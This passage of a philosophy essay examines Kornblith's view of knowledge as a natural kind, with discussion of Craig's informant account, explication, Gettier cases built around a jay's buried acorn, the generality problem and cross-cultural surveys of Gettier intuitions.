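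This early concept depends on what a particular person needs at the time. It changes as people start to recommend informants to others. An informant who is good enough for one person may not be good enough for somebody with more at stake. For a label to suit everyone, people have to reserve it for informants who are very likely to be right and don't depend on luck. People also begin to say that someone knows something even when they can't reach that person or don't need to be told. Craig thinks this process leads to our present concept of knowledge.

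He means this as a simplified model, not a history of the distant past, and he tests it by asking whether it explains how people use the word "know". He also thinks the model explains why philosophers have found so many different definitions of knowledge attractive, since each describes something that often matters in an informant.

Craig concluded that knowledge, unlike water, doesn't exist independently of our concept of it. He wrote that "knowledge is not a given phenomenon" but something we mark off with a concept we created to meet certain needs. Kornblith replied in *Why Should We Care About the Concept of Knowledge?* (2012) that the concept is "of little epistemological interest." Gold's natural properties, such as its rarity, explain much of its important social role. Knowledge could likewise have a social role and still be a natural kind. Kornblith added that animals know things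 although they never mark out good informants.

The comparison with gold shows that something with a social role can still be a natural kind, but it doesn't answer Craig's question about why we draw the line between knowledge and ignorance where we do. Kornblith needs his own answer, because reliability comes in degrees. Bishop reports that Kornblith gives one on the last page of *Scientific Epistemology*, where he says that a process that produces knowledge must be "reliable enough to allow the species to survive in that environment." Bishop objects that any species that has survived for a long time has processes that meet this standard, so all its true beliefs would count as knowledge.

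The nervous bird from the previous section, which takes every rustle for a hawk, shows how serious this objection is. If survival is enough for knowledge, the bird knows that there is a hawk on the few occasions when there is one. Craig can explain that this seems wrong because a bird that always reports a hawk would be useless as an informant about hawks, even if its fear serves it well.

But Craig's theory also depends on something like what Kornblith is studying. People would have no use for a label for good informants unless some people were reliably right. Once the label no longer depends on who is asking, most of the original requirements matter less, but it still matters that the informant is very likely to be right. This is close to Kornblith's account of knowledge. Craig explains why people care about this state and perhaps how much reliability they demand, but he doesn't show that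 they created it.

Kusch and McKenna also think the two approaches are compatible. They argue that Craig needn't deny that knowledge is a natural kind, because Boyd himself says that human interests are "partly definitive of natural kinds." They add that people who begin by using the concept to identify good informants will find it useful for explaining behaviour too. If we take Smith to be a good informant about where the tigers are, we can explain why he avoids a certain valley. And even if knowledge is a natural kind, they think it is worth asking how people came to pick it out, as historians have asked about water.

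Some critics who object to Kornblith's reliance on a single science also argue that researchers who study social phenomena need to look at people's concepts. A historian of democracy, for example, has to consider what the people she studies thought democracy was.

Their appeal to Boyd shows less than they suggest. Zoologists' interests may explain why they group animals by descent, but wolves have common ancestors regardless of those interests. Similarly, our need for informants might explain why we have a word for knowledge without explaining what knowers have in common. Kornblith can accept Craig's explanation of why we have the word.

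Some uses of "know" also seem to have little to do with finding informants. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken gives the example of telling a friend that Galileo knew in 1616 that the earth orbits the sun. Both people already know this, so neither needs Galileo to tell them. Kusch and McKenna suggest that the speaker is calling Galileo a good informant for his own time, though they also allow that the concept has more than one function. Either way, people can recognise that somebody knows something without needing the information themselves, as Kornblith does when he says that a plover knows where its nest is.

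### What we ought to believe

Jaegwon Kim objected to Quine that describing how people form beliefs doesn't establish which beliefs are justified. This objection seems to apply to ethology too. An ethologist can report that plovers are usually right about predators, but it isn't clear how we could conclude from this that a person ought to believe what her evidence supports.

Kornblith thinks epistemic norms come from our desires. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, calls the account "as simple as it is bold", because it applies whatever a person desires. Anyone who wants something has to choose between ways of getting it by weighing their benefits and drawbacks. If her beliefs about these are false, she is likely to choose badly. So whatever she wants, she has a reason to form beliefs in ways that tend to produce true ones.

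These norms are conditional, like the advice to leave now if you want to catch the train. But everyone wants something, so the norms apply to everyone who makes decisions in this way, and even someone with no curiosity has a reason to care about the truth.

Kornblith's argument works less well for beliefs that don't affect any decision. Suppose someone guesses how many blades of grass are on a distant lawn and firmly believes his guess. His belief is almost certainly false, but it may never do him harm. Kornblith could say that we need good general habits of belief, since we can't tell in advance which beliefs will matter. That is a reason not to make a habit of guessing. But if the man guesses only about lawns, and never acts on his guesses, Kornblith's argument gives him little reason to stop, even though he has no good grounds for what he believes.

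Useful false beliefs are harder to deal with. Suppose a woman is seriously ill, and her doctor tells her correctly that she has a 20% chance of recovery, but she believes that it is 60%. She has to decide whether to spend her savings on a journey now or keep them for later. The journey is worth 10 units to her. The savings will be worth 20 units if she recovers and nothing if she doesn't. Keeping them is therefore worth:

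- at the true chance: 0.2 × 20 = 4
- at the chance she believes in: 0.6 × 20 = 12

She ought to take the journey, since 10 is more than 4, but because of her false belief she keeps her savings. She loses 6 units on average through this mistake, as Kornblith would expect. But if her optimism also gives her comfort worth 8 units, she is 2 units better off than if she had believed her doctor.

Kornblith replies that to find out whether the false belief is worth having, someone has to work out its harms and benefits, and that this calculation is useless unless the information in it is true. So truth matters especially even to people who care only about happiness, because they need true beliefs to find out what will make them happy. This is a good argument for caring about truth in general, but in this case the accurate calculation shows that the woman is better off with a false belief. We would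 still say that her evidence doesn't support it. What she ought to believe given her evidence can therefore differ from what it would be best for her to believe given her desires, and Kornblith's argument is mainly about the latter.

*A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* objects more generally to the idea that a theory of knowledge is normative because knowledge is useful. People enjoy sweets, but this doesn't make the engineering of sweets normative. Nor does the fact that we ought to avoid nuclear explosions make nuclear physics normative. In each case, the science explains how something works, and whether we should want it is a separate judgement. Kornblith explains the value of knowledge by its help in meeting biological needs, and the handout objects that he is thereby relying on a judgement of this kind, that meeting those needs is worthwhile.

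Against the first objection, Kornblith can point out that knowledge is more widely useful than sweets, since people need it to get almost anything else. He can avoid the second by starting from what people actually want, whether or not it is good for them. He also compares knowledge to health, which he counts as a natural kind even though it is normative. Physiologists can find out what keeps people healthy, and people have a reason to follow their advice because they want to be healthy. Similarly, psychologists can find out which ways of forming beliefs are reliable.

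This answer to Kim isn't enough for someone who thinks we ought to follow our evidence regardless of what we want. Kornblith can deny that we have this unconditional duty, but he can't get that conclusion from ethology, because ethologists don't study what anyone ought to believe. A plover can be better or worse at detecting foxes, and it has a strong interest in being better, but it can't take advice about how to improve.

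## Can the phenomenon be picked out before the concept is analysed?

BonJour and Kornblith can disagree about whether a reliable clairvoyant knows anything only if they mean the same thing by "knows". Kornblith thinks they do, because the word refers to a real kind in the world. His critics think the two must share a concept to be talking about the same thing. They argue that an investigator has to tell knowledge apart from everything else in order to study it, and that whatever lets her do this is her concept of knowledge. If she hasn't worked out what the concept covers, she could study the wrong thing without noticing. The critics conclude that she has to analyse the concept first, and a successful analysis may leave her little to discover.

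### Changing the subject

Suppose someone says that knowledge is a feeling of confidence, and then reports that people know many falsehoods. We would be inclined to answer that this person isn't talking about knowledge. Frank Jackson's explanation is that the person has given up something central to the concept, namely truth. In a passage Kornblith quotes, Jackson asks how else anyone could change the subject, and whether giving up something less central would be a better way to do it.

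The causal theory of reference provides another way. Imagine settlers who take the word "gold" to an island that has only pyrite. They still believe that gold is a shiny yellow metal, and they teach the word to their children by pointing at pyrite. After a few centuries, the islanders' word plausibly refers to pyrite. The subject has changed although nobody gave up a central belief. The alchemists, by contrast, were badly wrong about what gold is but were still talking about gold.

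This answers Jackson's question, but it doesn't show that "knowledge" works the same way. We don't feel that the man with the theory about confidence has made a surprising claim about knowledge that we ought to test.

Goldman agrees with Jackson about what counts as changing the subject, and wants philosophers to describe the ordinary notion of knowledge first. Kornblith objects that chemists didn't start with folk chemistry. But chemists could put a lump of metal on the bench and ask what it was, which nobody can do with knowledge. An epistemologist can point to a woman looking out of a window at the rain, but she is in many states at once, and he still has to say which one he means.

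### Many candidates

Reviewing Kornblith's selected papers for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Goldman lists several states that an empirical study of knowledge might be about. Kornblith chooses true belief that comes from a reliable process, but the study could also be about true belief alone, or justified belief whether or not it is true. Each repair that philosophers proposed after Gettier adds another candidate. Animals or people are in all these states, so an investigator could study any of them. Goldman concludes that the investigator needs some prior way to choose, and he expects it to be much like the traditional one of asking which states speakers intuitively count as knowing.

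Goldman had made the same point in 2005, in an exchange that Olsson quotes. He asked why knowledge isn't just belief, if ethologists have shown that belief is a natural kind. Kornblith says that knowledge is more than true belief, but Goldman doubted that Kornblith could have learned this from ethologists.

Kornblith replied with a story about an early chemist who has vinegar and some other acids in his laboratory and wants to find out what they have in common. A second investigator offers to help, but clearly misunderstands the project and brings shoes, ships, sealing wax and his pet dog. Kornblith grants that explaining this mistake takes some conceptual analysis, but calls the amount "utterly trivial". He thinks epistemologists need exactly as much as chemists do.

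This means conceding that the investigator relies on her concept after all. But using a concept is much easier than analysing it. People sorted acids from other liquids long before they had a good definition. In the eighteenth century Antoine Lavoisier thought that all acids contained oxygen, but chemists later found that hydrochloric acid contains none. They could discover his mistake because they went on counting hydrochloric acid as an acid despite his theory.

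The reply works for the case of the man with the dog, but Goldman's candidates are much closer together. Every reliably produced true belief is also a true belief, so someone who thinks knowledge is true belief could start with the same samples as Kornblith. Throwing out bad samples won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about which kind the good ones are samples of.

### A gold ring

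Philosophers of language call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Suppose someone holds up an eighteen-carat gold ring and says, "Let's call this kind of stuff 'gold'." The ring is a sample of gold, but it is also a sample of metal, and of an alloy, since a quarter of it is other metals, such as copper and silver. If she says "thing" instead of "stuff", she might be naming rings, or jewellery. Pointing at the ring doesn't determine which kind she is naming, because the ring is an example of all of them.

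The standard account of naming seems to leave open which kind a concept picks out. *Knowledge of Manifest Natural Kinds* quotes Kripke's description of the original concept of a cat as "that kind of thing, where the kind can be identified by paradigmatic instances." But a typical cat is also a typical mammal, so the same instances could identify either kind.

More samples help a little. If the speaker adds a coin and a nugget, she can't be naming rings. But all three are metal, so she also needs contrasting cases that she wants the word to exclude, such as a copper pan and an iron nail. According to Kuukkanen, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn developed a theory like this, in which sets of similar and dissimilar things fix what a word refers to.

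The problem would also be smaller if natural kinds never overlapped. *Externalism without Essentialism* attributes this assumption to Kripke, who doesn't state it but seems to need it to explain how people name a kind. Kornblith can't easily make the same assumption, though, because gold and metal both seem to be natural kinds, and all gold is metal.

His better answer appeals to what the speaker is curious about. She noticed that certain lumps were yellow, heavy and soft, and she wants to know why. The structure of gold atoms explains these features, whereas being a ring explains none of them and being a metal explains too little. Her question therefore determines which kind she is referring to. But to ask it, she has to describe the features that interest her. The description can be short and partly wrong, but it still helps determine which kind she means in a way that pointing can't.

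The woman at the window has a true belief that it is raining, produced by good eyesight. She also has reasons for it, could give them if asked, and will remember the rain this evening. An epistemologist can use contrasting cases here too. A person who correctly guesses the result of a coin toss doesn't know it, so knowledge isn't just true belief. A careful historian who believes what an excellent forgery says doesn't know it either, so knowledge isn't just justified belief. Nearly everyone accepts these verdicts, and Kornblith could use them to answer Goldman's question about why knowledge is more than true belief. He would be relying on ordinary judgements about what people know, but only easy ones.

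In the easy cases, the woman is reliable and also has reasons for her belief, so these cases don't show which of the two makes it knowledge. To find out, we need a case in which someone has one without the other.

### Disagreement about the samples

Philosophers disagree most about those cases. Internalists share BonJour's view that a knower needs access to good reasons, and externalists, such as Kornblith, deny it. Bermúdez points out that people can anchor the words "gold" and "water" to standard samples because they agree on what those samples are. He doubts that epistemologists have any such samples of knowledge, since "an internalist's canonical example of knowledge is an externalist's outlier." For the same reason, counterexamples that seem decisive to one side rarely persuade the other. Bermúdez thinks Kornblith is offering new standard samples, taken from ethology.

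Kornblith agreed that some examples are too controversial to help choose between theories, and said he tries to avoid them. He argues that internalists can't account for the cases they regard as standard. This is a fair way to argue against internalists, but it doesn't make a plover's belief about a fox one of the agreed samples, and BonJour holds that animals have no knowledge at all.

Bermúdez overstates the disagreement somewhat, since both sides accept that the woman at the window knows, and they agree on many cases like hers. Knowledge is harder to study than gold because the agreed cases fit both theories. People who disagreed about whether a yellow lump was gold could find out what explained the colour and softness of the agreed samples, then check whether the lump had it too.

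Kornblith could try the same thing with knowledge. Suppose we want to explain why the woman takes an umbrella and stays dry. Her reliable eyesight seems to explain this, and her ability to give reasons adds nothing, so by this test reliability is what matters about the agreed samples. But an internalist may instead ask, for example, why it is reasonable for her to be sure that it is raining, and he will then pick out a different feature of the same samples. The two philosophers can agree about every fact about the woman and still study different things because they began with different questions.

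Bermúdez suggests how both could be right. People associate the word "water" with a stereotype, that of a clear liquid that falls as rain, which is different from water's chemical nature. Similarly, conceptual analysts may have been clarifying the stereotype of knowledge while naturalists look for its real nature. He adds that this will be hard to work out for knowledge, because doing so depends on having agreed samples.

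### Is "knowledge" a word like "gold"?

Even if knowledge is a natural kind, the word "knowledge" might not work as "gold" does. Suppose jewellers use the word "yellowprice" for any yellow metal that costs more than silver, and gold happens to be the only one. Everything they call yellowprice is then gold, which is a natural kind. But their word applies to anything that fits the description, so if someone invented a yellow alloy that cost more than silver, it would be yellowprice too. To learn what makes something yellowprice, we should therefore ask jewellers what they mean by the word, rather than ask chemists what gold is.

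Horvath made this general point in his 2016 criticism of Kornblith, arguing that even if knowledge is a natural kind, it doesn't follow that the concept of knowledge is a natural-kind concept. Someone who wants to rule out conceptual analysis has to defend the claim about the concept separately, and he thought two differences counted against it. First, people's early ideas about a natural kind can be entirely wrong, whereas proposed definitions of knowledge don't seem to fail so completely. Second, philosophers who analyse knowledge don't suffer from what he called "a priori conceptual obliviousness", roughly the position of an ancient goldsmith, who could never have worked out the nature of gold by thinking about it.

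The history of the subject gives Horvath some support. The definitions of knowledge philosophers have abandoned mostly required truth and belief, and failed because of some further condition. Kornblith's favourite example of a past mistake is Descartes's demand for certainty, but Descartes didn't think anyone could know a falsehood, so his mistake looks smaller than the alchemists'. Kornblith could answer that a belief may be widespread and long-lived because nobody has yet tested it properly.

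Kumar (2014), in *"Knowledge" as a natural kind term*, uses an argument about meaning, rather than data about how people speak, to defend the comparison with gold. He begins with a difficulty for his own view. If "knowledge" refers to whatever kind has the right historical connection with our use of the word, knowledge could turn out to be almost anything. Suppose neuroscientists found that all the original samples shared a certain kind of memory trace, and that many false beliefs had it too. We wouldn't conclude that people know falsehoods. We expect a state to meet some standard, such as being true, before we call it knowledge, whatever its connection with the word. Kumar argues that this is a problem only for the simplest version of the theory, on which reference is direct. He argues that a more plausible version avoids the problem while still making what a word refers to depend partly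 on the world outside the speaker's mind.

If he is right, philosophers can treat "knowledge" as a natural-kind term without accepting absurd discoveries about knowledge. But any theory that rules out the memory trace must use some standard for knowledge to help determine what the word refers to. That makes "knowledge" less like "gold" and gives Jackson some of what he wanted.

It may also be impossible to tell in advance what sort of word "knowledge" is. Wikforss, in *Naming natural kinds*, rejects the view that being a natural-kind term is part of the meaning of a word like "water", so that speakers can tell this without investigation. She compares it with the view that "water" is a natural-kind term only if water turns out to be a natural kind. On this second view, Kornblith doesn't have to prove anything about the word "knowledge" before he starts work. But finding that knowledge is a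 natural kind wouldn't answer Horvath, because that is necessary but not sufficient for "knowledge" to be a natural-kind term.

The answer determines how good armchair judgements are as evidence. If our concept of knowledge works like the jewellers' concept of yellowprice, judgements about imagined cases are good evidence. *Philosophical Concepts as Natural Kind Concepts* considers the other possibility, that philosophical concepts pick out important kinds even though the people who have them know little about what those kinds are. People with a poor concept of water improved it by learning about water. A philosopher in an armchair judges each new case with the concept she already has, so she can't count on improving it in this way.

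### Explication

Carnap's method of explication lets philosophers start from the ordinary concept without deferring to it afterwards. They first make clear which everyday concept they mean, usually with a few examples and an informal explanation, and then replace it. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, but Carnap allowed considerable differences between the two if they made the new concept more useful.

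Astronomers did something like this in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto has not cleared its neighbourhood, so it stopped being a planet. The astronomers decided that a different grouping would be more useful. They didn't analyse what people had meant by "planet" in every possible case, or find out that Pluto had never been a planet, as one might find out that a lump had never been gold.

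Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, recommends explication to critics of intuition, who seldom explain how else philosophers should characterise concepts. Olsson goes further and argues that some of these critics can be read as already practising it. Besides Kornblith, he discusses Timothy Williamson, who thinks that nobody can analyse knowledge in terms of belief and uses knowledge to explain belief and evidence. Williamson also agrees with Kornblith that epistemologists study knowledge, not the concept of it. Olsson thinks both must explain how we can refer to knowledge except through our concept of it, which he calls the problem of access. Goldman had raised this problem against Kornblith, and Jackson raised a version of it against Williamson.

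Olsson thinks the problem doesn't arise for an explicator, who admits from the start that he relies on the ordinary concept and needs only a rough account of it. Kornblith's remark about trivial conceptual analysis is almost exactly Carnap's first step in explication, though it looks like a late addition to Kornblith's own theory.

The translation weakens Kornblith's criticism of Descartes, however. A sailor in 1700 who called a whale a fish was wrong if "fish" already referred to a natural kind that excludes whales. But if zoologists later replaced a loose concept with a better one, what he said was true by the standards of the old concept. Kornblith wants to say that Descartes was likewise wrong about knowledge, but an explicator can say only that Descartes's concept was less useful for understanding science.

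Explicators can also accept several of Goldman's candidates at once, with each group of researchers using the concept that suits it. Olsson reports that in 1999 Goldman himself equated knowledge with true belief for the purposes of social epistemology, the study of how groups and institutions affect what people believe. True belief may be enough for someone studying whether newspapers make their readers better informed, while ethologists may need reliability as well.

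Chemists ended up with more than one concept of an acid. In 1923 Johannes Brønsted and Thomas Lowry independently defined acids as substances that give up hydrogen ions, and Gilbert Lewis proposed a wider definition that counts substances that accept a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride, which contains no hydrogen, is an acid by Lewis's definition but not by Brønsted and Lowry's. Chemists use whichever definition is more convenient. Kornblith's own example therefore shows that people can begin with good samples and a trivial description and still arrive at two useful kinds. He can accept this for acids, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim to have the only viable account of knowledge.

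Explication also raises again the complaint about changing the subject. In 1963 P. F. Strawson compared explicators to someone who offers a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. In *Explication Defended*, Maher thinks that Carnap's reply was inadequate and tries to give a better one. How far Strawson's comparison applies depends on what the epistemologist was asking. A concept from ethology may be just what she needs if she wanted to know how animals get around so well, but it may not help if she wanted to know when she is entitled to be sure of something.

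Shepherd and Justus, in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, notice a related gap in Carnap's account. He discussed empirical concepts, like fish, and logical ones, but many concepts philosophers care about are normative. Shepherd and Justus also think surveys and experiments on ordinary judgements can help with the first step, by showing what the everyday concept contains. Kornblith has little interest in such surveys, but he could hardly object to using one to rule out the man with the dog.

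### How much description is enough?

Both sides agree that an investigator needs some description to begin with. Even Kripke and Putnam accept that people who fix what a word refers to thereby know something about the kind without investigating it. According to Nimtz (2004), they disagree with Jackson and David Chalmers about how much people can know this way. Kripke and Putnam, whom Nimtz supports, think that all substantial knowledge about a natural kind has to come from experience. Jackson and Chalmers think that fixing reference gives people knowledge substantial enough to make conceptual analysis worthwhile.

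People once knew little more about gold than that it was whatever kind most of these yellow lumps belonged to, a description that includes nothing about protons. A comparable starting description of knowledge might be "getting something right, and not just by luck". This description is short but substantive, since it excludes two of the candidates on Goldman's list, and philosophers have argued for sixty years about what "not just by luck" requires.

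The two sides also disagree about whether later discoveries can overturn the description. A chemist can give up the belief that gold is yellow, and very small particles of gold suspended in water do look red. Suppose ethologists found that the state that best explains how birds survive includes many useful false alarms. Kornblith would have to say either that some knowledge is false or that this state isn't knowledge. The first answer fits his method better, but very few people would accept it. If he gave the second, he would be using part of the ordinary concept to overrule the science, and colour was never used that way to decide what counts as gold.

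## Does the natural-kind approach avoid Gettier counterexamples?

A jay buries an acorn beside a fence post. While the jay is away, another jay digs up the acorn and eats it. Later an acorn falls from an oak overhead and rolls into the open hole, and leaves blow over it. The first jay comes back the next day, expecting to find food beside the post, and finds some.

The jay's belief that there was food beside the post was true. It was also reliably produced, assuming that jays remember their hiding places well and usually find their food where they left it. So if knowledge is reliably produced true belief, the jay knew that there was food there. But it was right only by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, and many people would deny that it knew.

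The jay did know where it had buried its acorn, but because of the theft, its belief that there was food there now was true only by coincidence.

Kornblith allows a theory to ignore cases that the laws of nature rule out, but this doesn't help here, because theft by jays and falling acorns are ordinary events. A single jay can hide several thousand acorns in one autumn, so something like this has probably happened.

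### Does knowledge belong to beliefs or to capacities?

One could deny that the theory has to determine whether this particular belief is knowledge. Bermúdez reads Kornblith as applying "knowledge" primarily to an animal's capacities. On this reading, the jay knows a lot about where its food is because its memory is good. An unusual case involving one acorn doesn't change that, so it isn't a counterexample.

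But this reading makes it hard to describe ordinary mistakes. If no second acorn had fallen, the jay would have dug in an empty hole, although its memory would have been just as good. We want to say that it knew about its other acorns but not about this one, and to do so we have to apply the word "know" to single beliefs.

Kornblith does this himself. He told Marshall that ethologists use the term "items of knowledge" for "the true beliefs which are the typical product of these reliable capacities." Kornblith's 2006 reply to Bermúdez refers to the knowledge "embodied in our first-order beliefs" and doesn't take up the idea that knowledge belongs mainly to capacities. The abstract of his *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* equates knowledge with reliably produced true belief. Taken literally, this implies that the jay knew.

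He doesn't draw this conclusion in the first chapter of his book, the 2006 reply or the interview, none of which contains a verdict on any Gettier case. He told Marshall that the Gettier problem absorbed him when he began studying philosophy, but that he lost interest because he wanted a theory that would explain something as well as fit people's intuitions. His formula therefore commits him to accepting that the jay knew, and his method gives him a reason not to be troubled by that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "intuitive counterexamples are to be expected" on his view.

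He used the word "typical" in his remark to Marshall, though, so he could exclude the jay's true belief because it isn't a typical product of the jay's memory. Jays don't usually find food in a hole that a thief has emptied. But he would then need a more complicated formula.

### Can a theory be right if it conflicts with intuition?

Accepting that the jay knew means disagreeing with most epistemologists about luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain to show how widely philosophers hold that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge. Reliabilists agree that lucky guesses aren't knowledge, so they need to explain why the jay is different. They can say that the jay, unlike a guesser, formed its belief in a good way, and that the luck came afterwards.

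Brian Weatherson's *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003) gives a more general defence of theories that conflict with intuition. He points out that we don't always give up a good theory when people's judgements go against it. For example, many people feel that a fair coin is due to land tails after five heads in a row, but we keep the theory of probability and look for an explanation of their mistake. Weatherson suggests that we might do the same with Gettier cases. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief is simple and agrees with our judgements about nearly all cases, while philosophers who tried to accommodate the exceptions ended up with complicated definitions.

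Weatherson's argument relies on David Lewis's view that a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it and partly on which of the possible meanings are natural, in the sense of marking real similarities between things. On this view, people's use of a word may not fit any natural property exactly, but if one comes close, the word refers to that property, and people are wrong about the few cases that don't fit. Weatherson argues only that Gettier's cases don't by themselves refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. He doesn't claim to have shown that the definition is correct.

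Kornblith could use the same argument for reliably produced true belief. Weatherson treats a definition of knowledge as an account of what the word means, and he counts intuitions as evidence for it, so a philosopher can accept his argument without giving up conceptual analysis. But he agrees with Kornblith that the world helps determine what our words refer to, and that even a judgement nearly everyone shares can be mistaken.

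The argument doesn't determine which simple theory we should accept. True belief is simpler than either justified true belief or reliably produced true belief. Weatherson can reply that this theory fits our use of "know" too poorly, because it counts every lucky guess as knowledge. But once we weigh fit against simplicity, a theory that excludes the jay's belief might do better than either of the others, if it isn't much more complicated.

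### A condition against luck

Ernest Sosa has such a theory, which he explains with an example from archery. A skilled archer shoots at a target, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. The shot is skilful and the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a performance "apt" if it succeeds because of the performer's skill, and he identifies knowledge with apt belief. The jay's case has the same structure. The theft made its belief false, as the first gust blew the arrow off course, and the second acorn made it true again, as the second gust blew the arrow back.

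Other philosophers hold that a true belief is knowledge if it has the right causal history. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) describes this as the naturalist's general strategy for dealing with Gettier cases. In a simple version, the fact that makes a belief true has to cause the belief. The jay's belief that there was food beside the post fails this test, because the second acorn played no part in causing it.

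Both theories have trouble with another case. Henry is driving through a county where someone has put up many barn façades, which look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is good and the barn causes his belief, but many philosophers judge that he doesn't know. Sosa accepts that Henry's belief is apt and therefore counts as knowledge, though not as what he calls reflective knowledge. Anyone who denies that Henry knows needs a stronger condition against luck.

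That condition can't exclude every kind of luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and learns a lot from it. She was lucky to win, but she still knows what she has read. We therefore have to say which kinds of luck rule out knowledge, and Kornblith would want a reason drawn from the study of animals instead of from our judgements about barn cases.

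Natural selection gives little reason to exclude the jay's belief, since the second acorn feeds the jay just as well as the first would have. Such coincidences are also too rare to affect the species. If a jay hides 3,000 acorns and this happens to one of them, the proportion it finds changes by about a thirtieth of a percentage point.

Experimenters do distinguish what an animal achieves by memory from what happens by chance. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported experiments in which scrub jays hid worms and peanuts in trays of sand. The experimenters removed the food before testing the birds, so that smell couldn't guide them, and recorded where they searched. But a jay whose acorn has been stolen also remembers where it hid it, and would do well on this test. The experiments measured memory of where food was hidden, which a bird can have whether its belief that food is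 there is true by luck, true in the ordinary way or false.

A better reason for excluding the belief is that a lucky true belief often comes with false ones. If an ethologist says the jay knew there was food beside the post, we would expect the jay to be right about related matters, such as whether its hiding place is safe, and we might predict that it can keep using the post. But another jay has found the place and may well rob it again. Reserving "knowledge" for beliefs that are true because the animal's capacities worked would help us avoid these mistaken predictions.

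Still, the ethologist could get the same result by saying that the jay is wrong about whether the place is safe. She doesn't need a special word for the belief about food. So the study of animals gives Kornblith a reason to add Sosa's condition, but not a very strong one.

Boyd's account of natural kinds allows for another answer. If knowledge is a cluster of properties, the jay's belief has most of them. It is true, comes from a good memory, and leads the jay to food. It lacks only the usual connection between the memory and the truth. It might be a borderline case, like the offspring of a wolf and a dog, in which case biologists wouldn't need to decide whether it is knowledge. Kornblith could reasonably say this, but then his theory wouldn't settle the question Gettier's readers were asking.

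### Which process produced the belief?

Reliabilism has another difficulty even if we ignore luck. We have assumed that the jay formed its belief by a reliable process. Reliability is a matter of how often something gives the right result, so only a type of process can be reliable. The jay's forming its belief was a single event, which belongs to many types, including remembering, remembering a hiding place and remembering a hiding place near a fence. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), argued that reliabilists have no principled way to say which type matters.

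To see why this is a problem, suppose that our jay has 200 hiding places and believes that each contains food. Another jay watched it hide food in 50 of them, including the hole beside the post.

| Type of process | Beliefs | True beliefs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a hiding place | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Remembering one that no other jay saw | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| Remembering one that another jay saw | 50 | 19 | 38% |
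| Remembering the hole beside the post | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If a process has to be right at least 75% of the time to produce knowledge, the jay's belief about the post comes from a good enough process if we use the first type, but not the third. If we use the last type, the process is perfectly reliable simply because the belief is true. By choosing types that narrow, we could make any true belief count as knowledge, including a lucky guess.

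The third type gives the answer many people want about the robbed jay, but for the wrong reason. It also implies that the jay doesn't know about an acorn it hid if another jay saw it do so but left the acorn alone.

Psychologists can at least rule out some of the types we might use. In 2001 Nathan Emery and Clayton reported that scrub jays that had stolen other birds' food behaved differently after another bird had watched them hide their own. When they were later alone, they often moved it to new places. If our jay is like them, it distinguishes between food it hid in private and food it hid in front of another bird. We have no similar reason to think that it treats holes beside fence posts as special.

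The philosopher James Beebe proposed a more systematic method in 2004. We begin with all the cases in which an animal solves the same problem with the same mental procedure. If some factor affects how often the procedure gives the right answer, we divide the cases by that factor, and we continue until no such factor is left. For our jay, we would start with the 80% in the first row and divide the cases according to whether another jay was watching.

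It is hard to know when to stop adding factors, though. Among the hiding places that another jay saw, it also matters whether that jay was hungry and whether it came back. If we include every factor of this kind, we end up with groups in which the beliefs are all true or all false, and reliability is then no different from truth. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argued in 2013 that Beebe's method leads either to this result or to no definite answer at all.

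Even if psychologists could identify the jay's mental procedure exactly, they still wouldn't know how reliable it is, because the same procedure would be much more reliable in a wood with no thieves. Kornblith ties knowledge to the environment in which an animal has to live, but that could mean this wood, this year or the whole range of the species. Ecologists can measure how common thieves are in each of these, but we can't work out from their measurements which one to use.

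Martin Jönsson suggested classifying the ways people form beliefs as we ordinarily do. He reported in 2013 that people who read descriptions of cases largely agreed about the type of process involved. This agreement may help a reliabilist who wants to explain how we use the word "know", but it is less useful to Kornblith, because he would be relying on the ordinary classification to decide what knowledge is.

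### Do people agree about Gettier cases?

Philosophers long assumed that nearly everyone would share their judgements about Gettier cases. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested this in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). They asked students at Rutgers University about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

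Of 66 students with a Western background, 49 (about 74%) said that Bob only believes it. But 13 of the 23 East Asian students and 14 of the 23 South Asian students said that he really knows. The paper argued that if intuitions differ between cultures, philosophers can't simply use their own to find out how everyone ought to reason.

Later researchers did not find this difference. In 2013 Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar reported an experiment with a wide range of Gettier cases. People were less willing to say that someone knows in these cases than in similar cases without the luck, and their answers didn't vary by ethnicity. Hamid Seyedsayamdost also failed to reproduce the original result. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the question about Bob word for word with an East Asian sample about two and a half times as large as the original, and found no cultural difference. The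 original result may have been due to chance, since the two groups that seemed to disagree with the Western students had only 23 members each.

Edouard Machery and colleagues extended the research to Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017). In one of their cases, a man phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a woman with his wife's name. She turns out to be someone else, but his wife is in another hospital. In all four countries, people judged some cases of justified true belief not to be knowledge. The researchers suggested that people everywhere may share an innate set of basic ideas about knowledge. Another study by Machery and many collaborators covered 24 sites in 23 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, and also found this judgement widespread.

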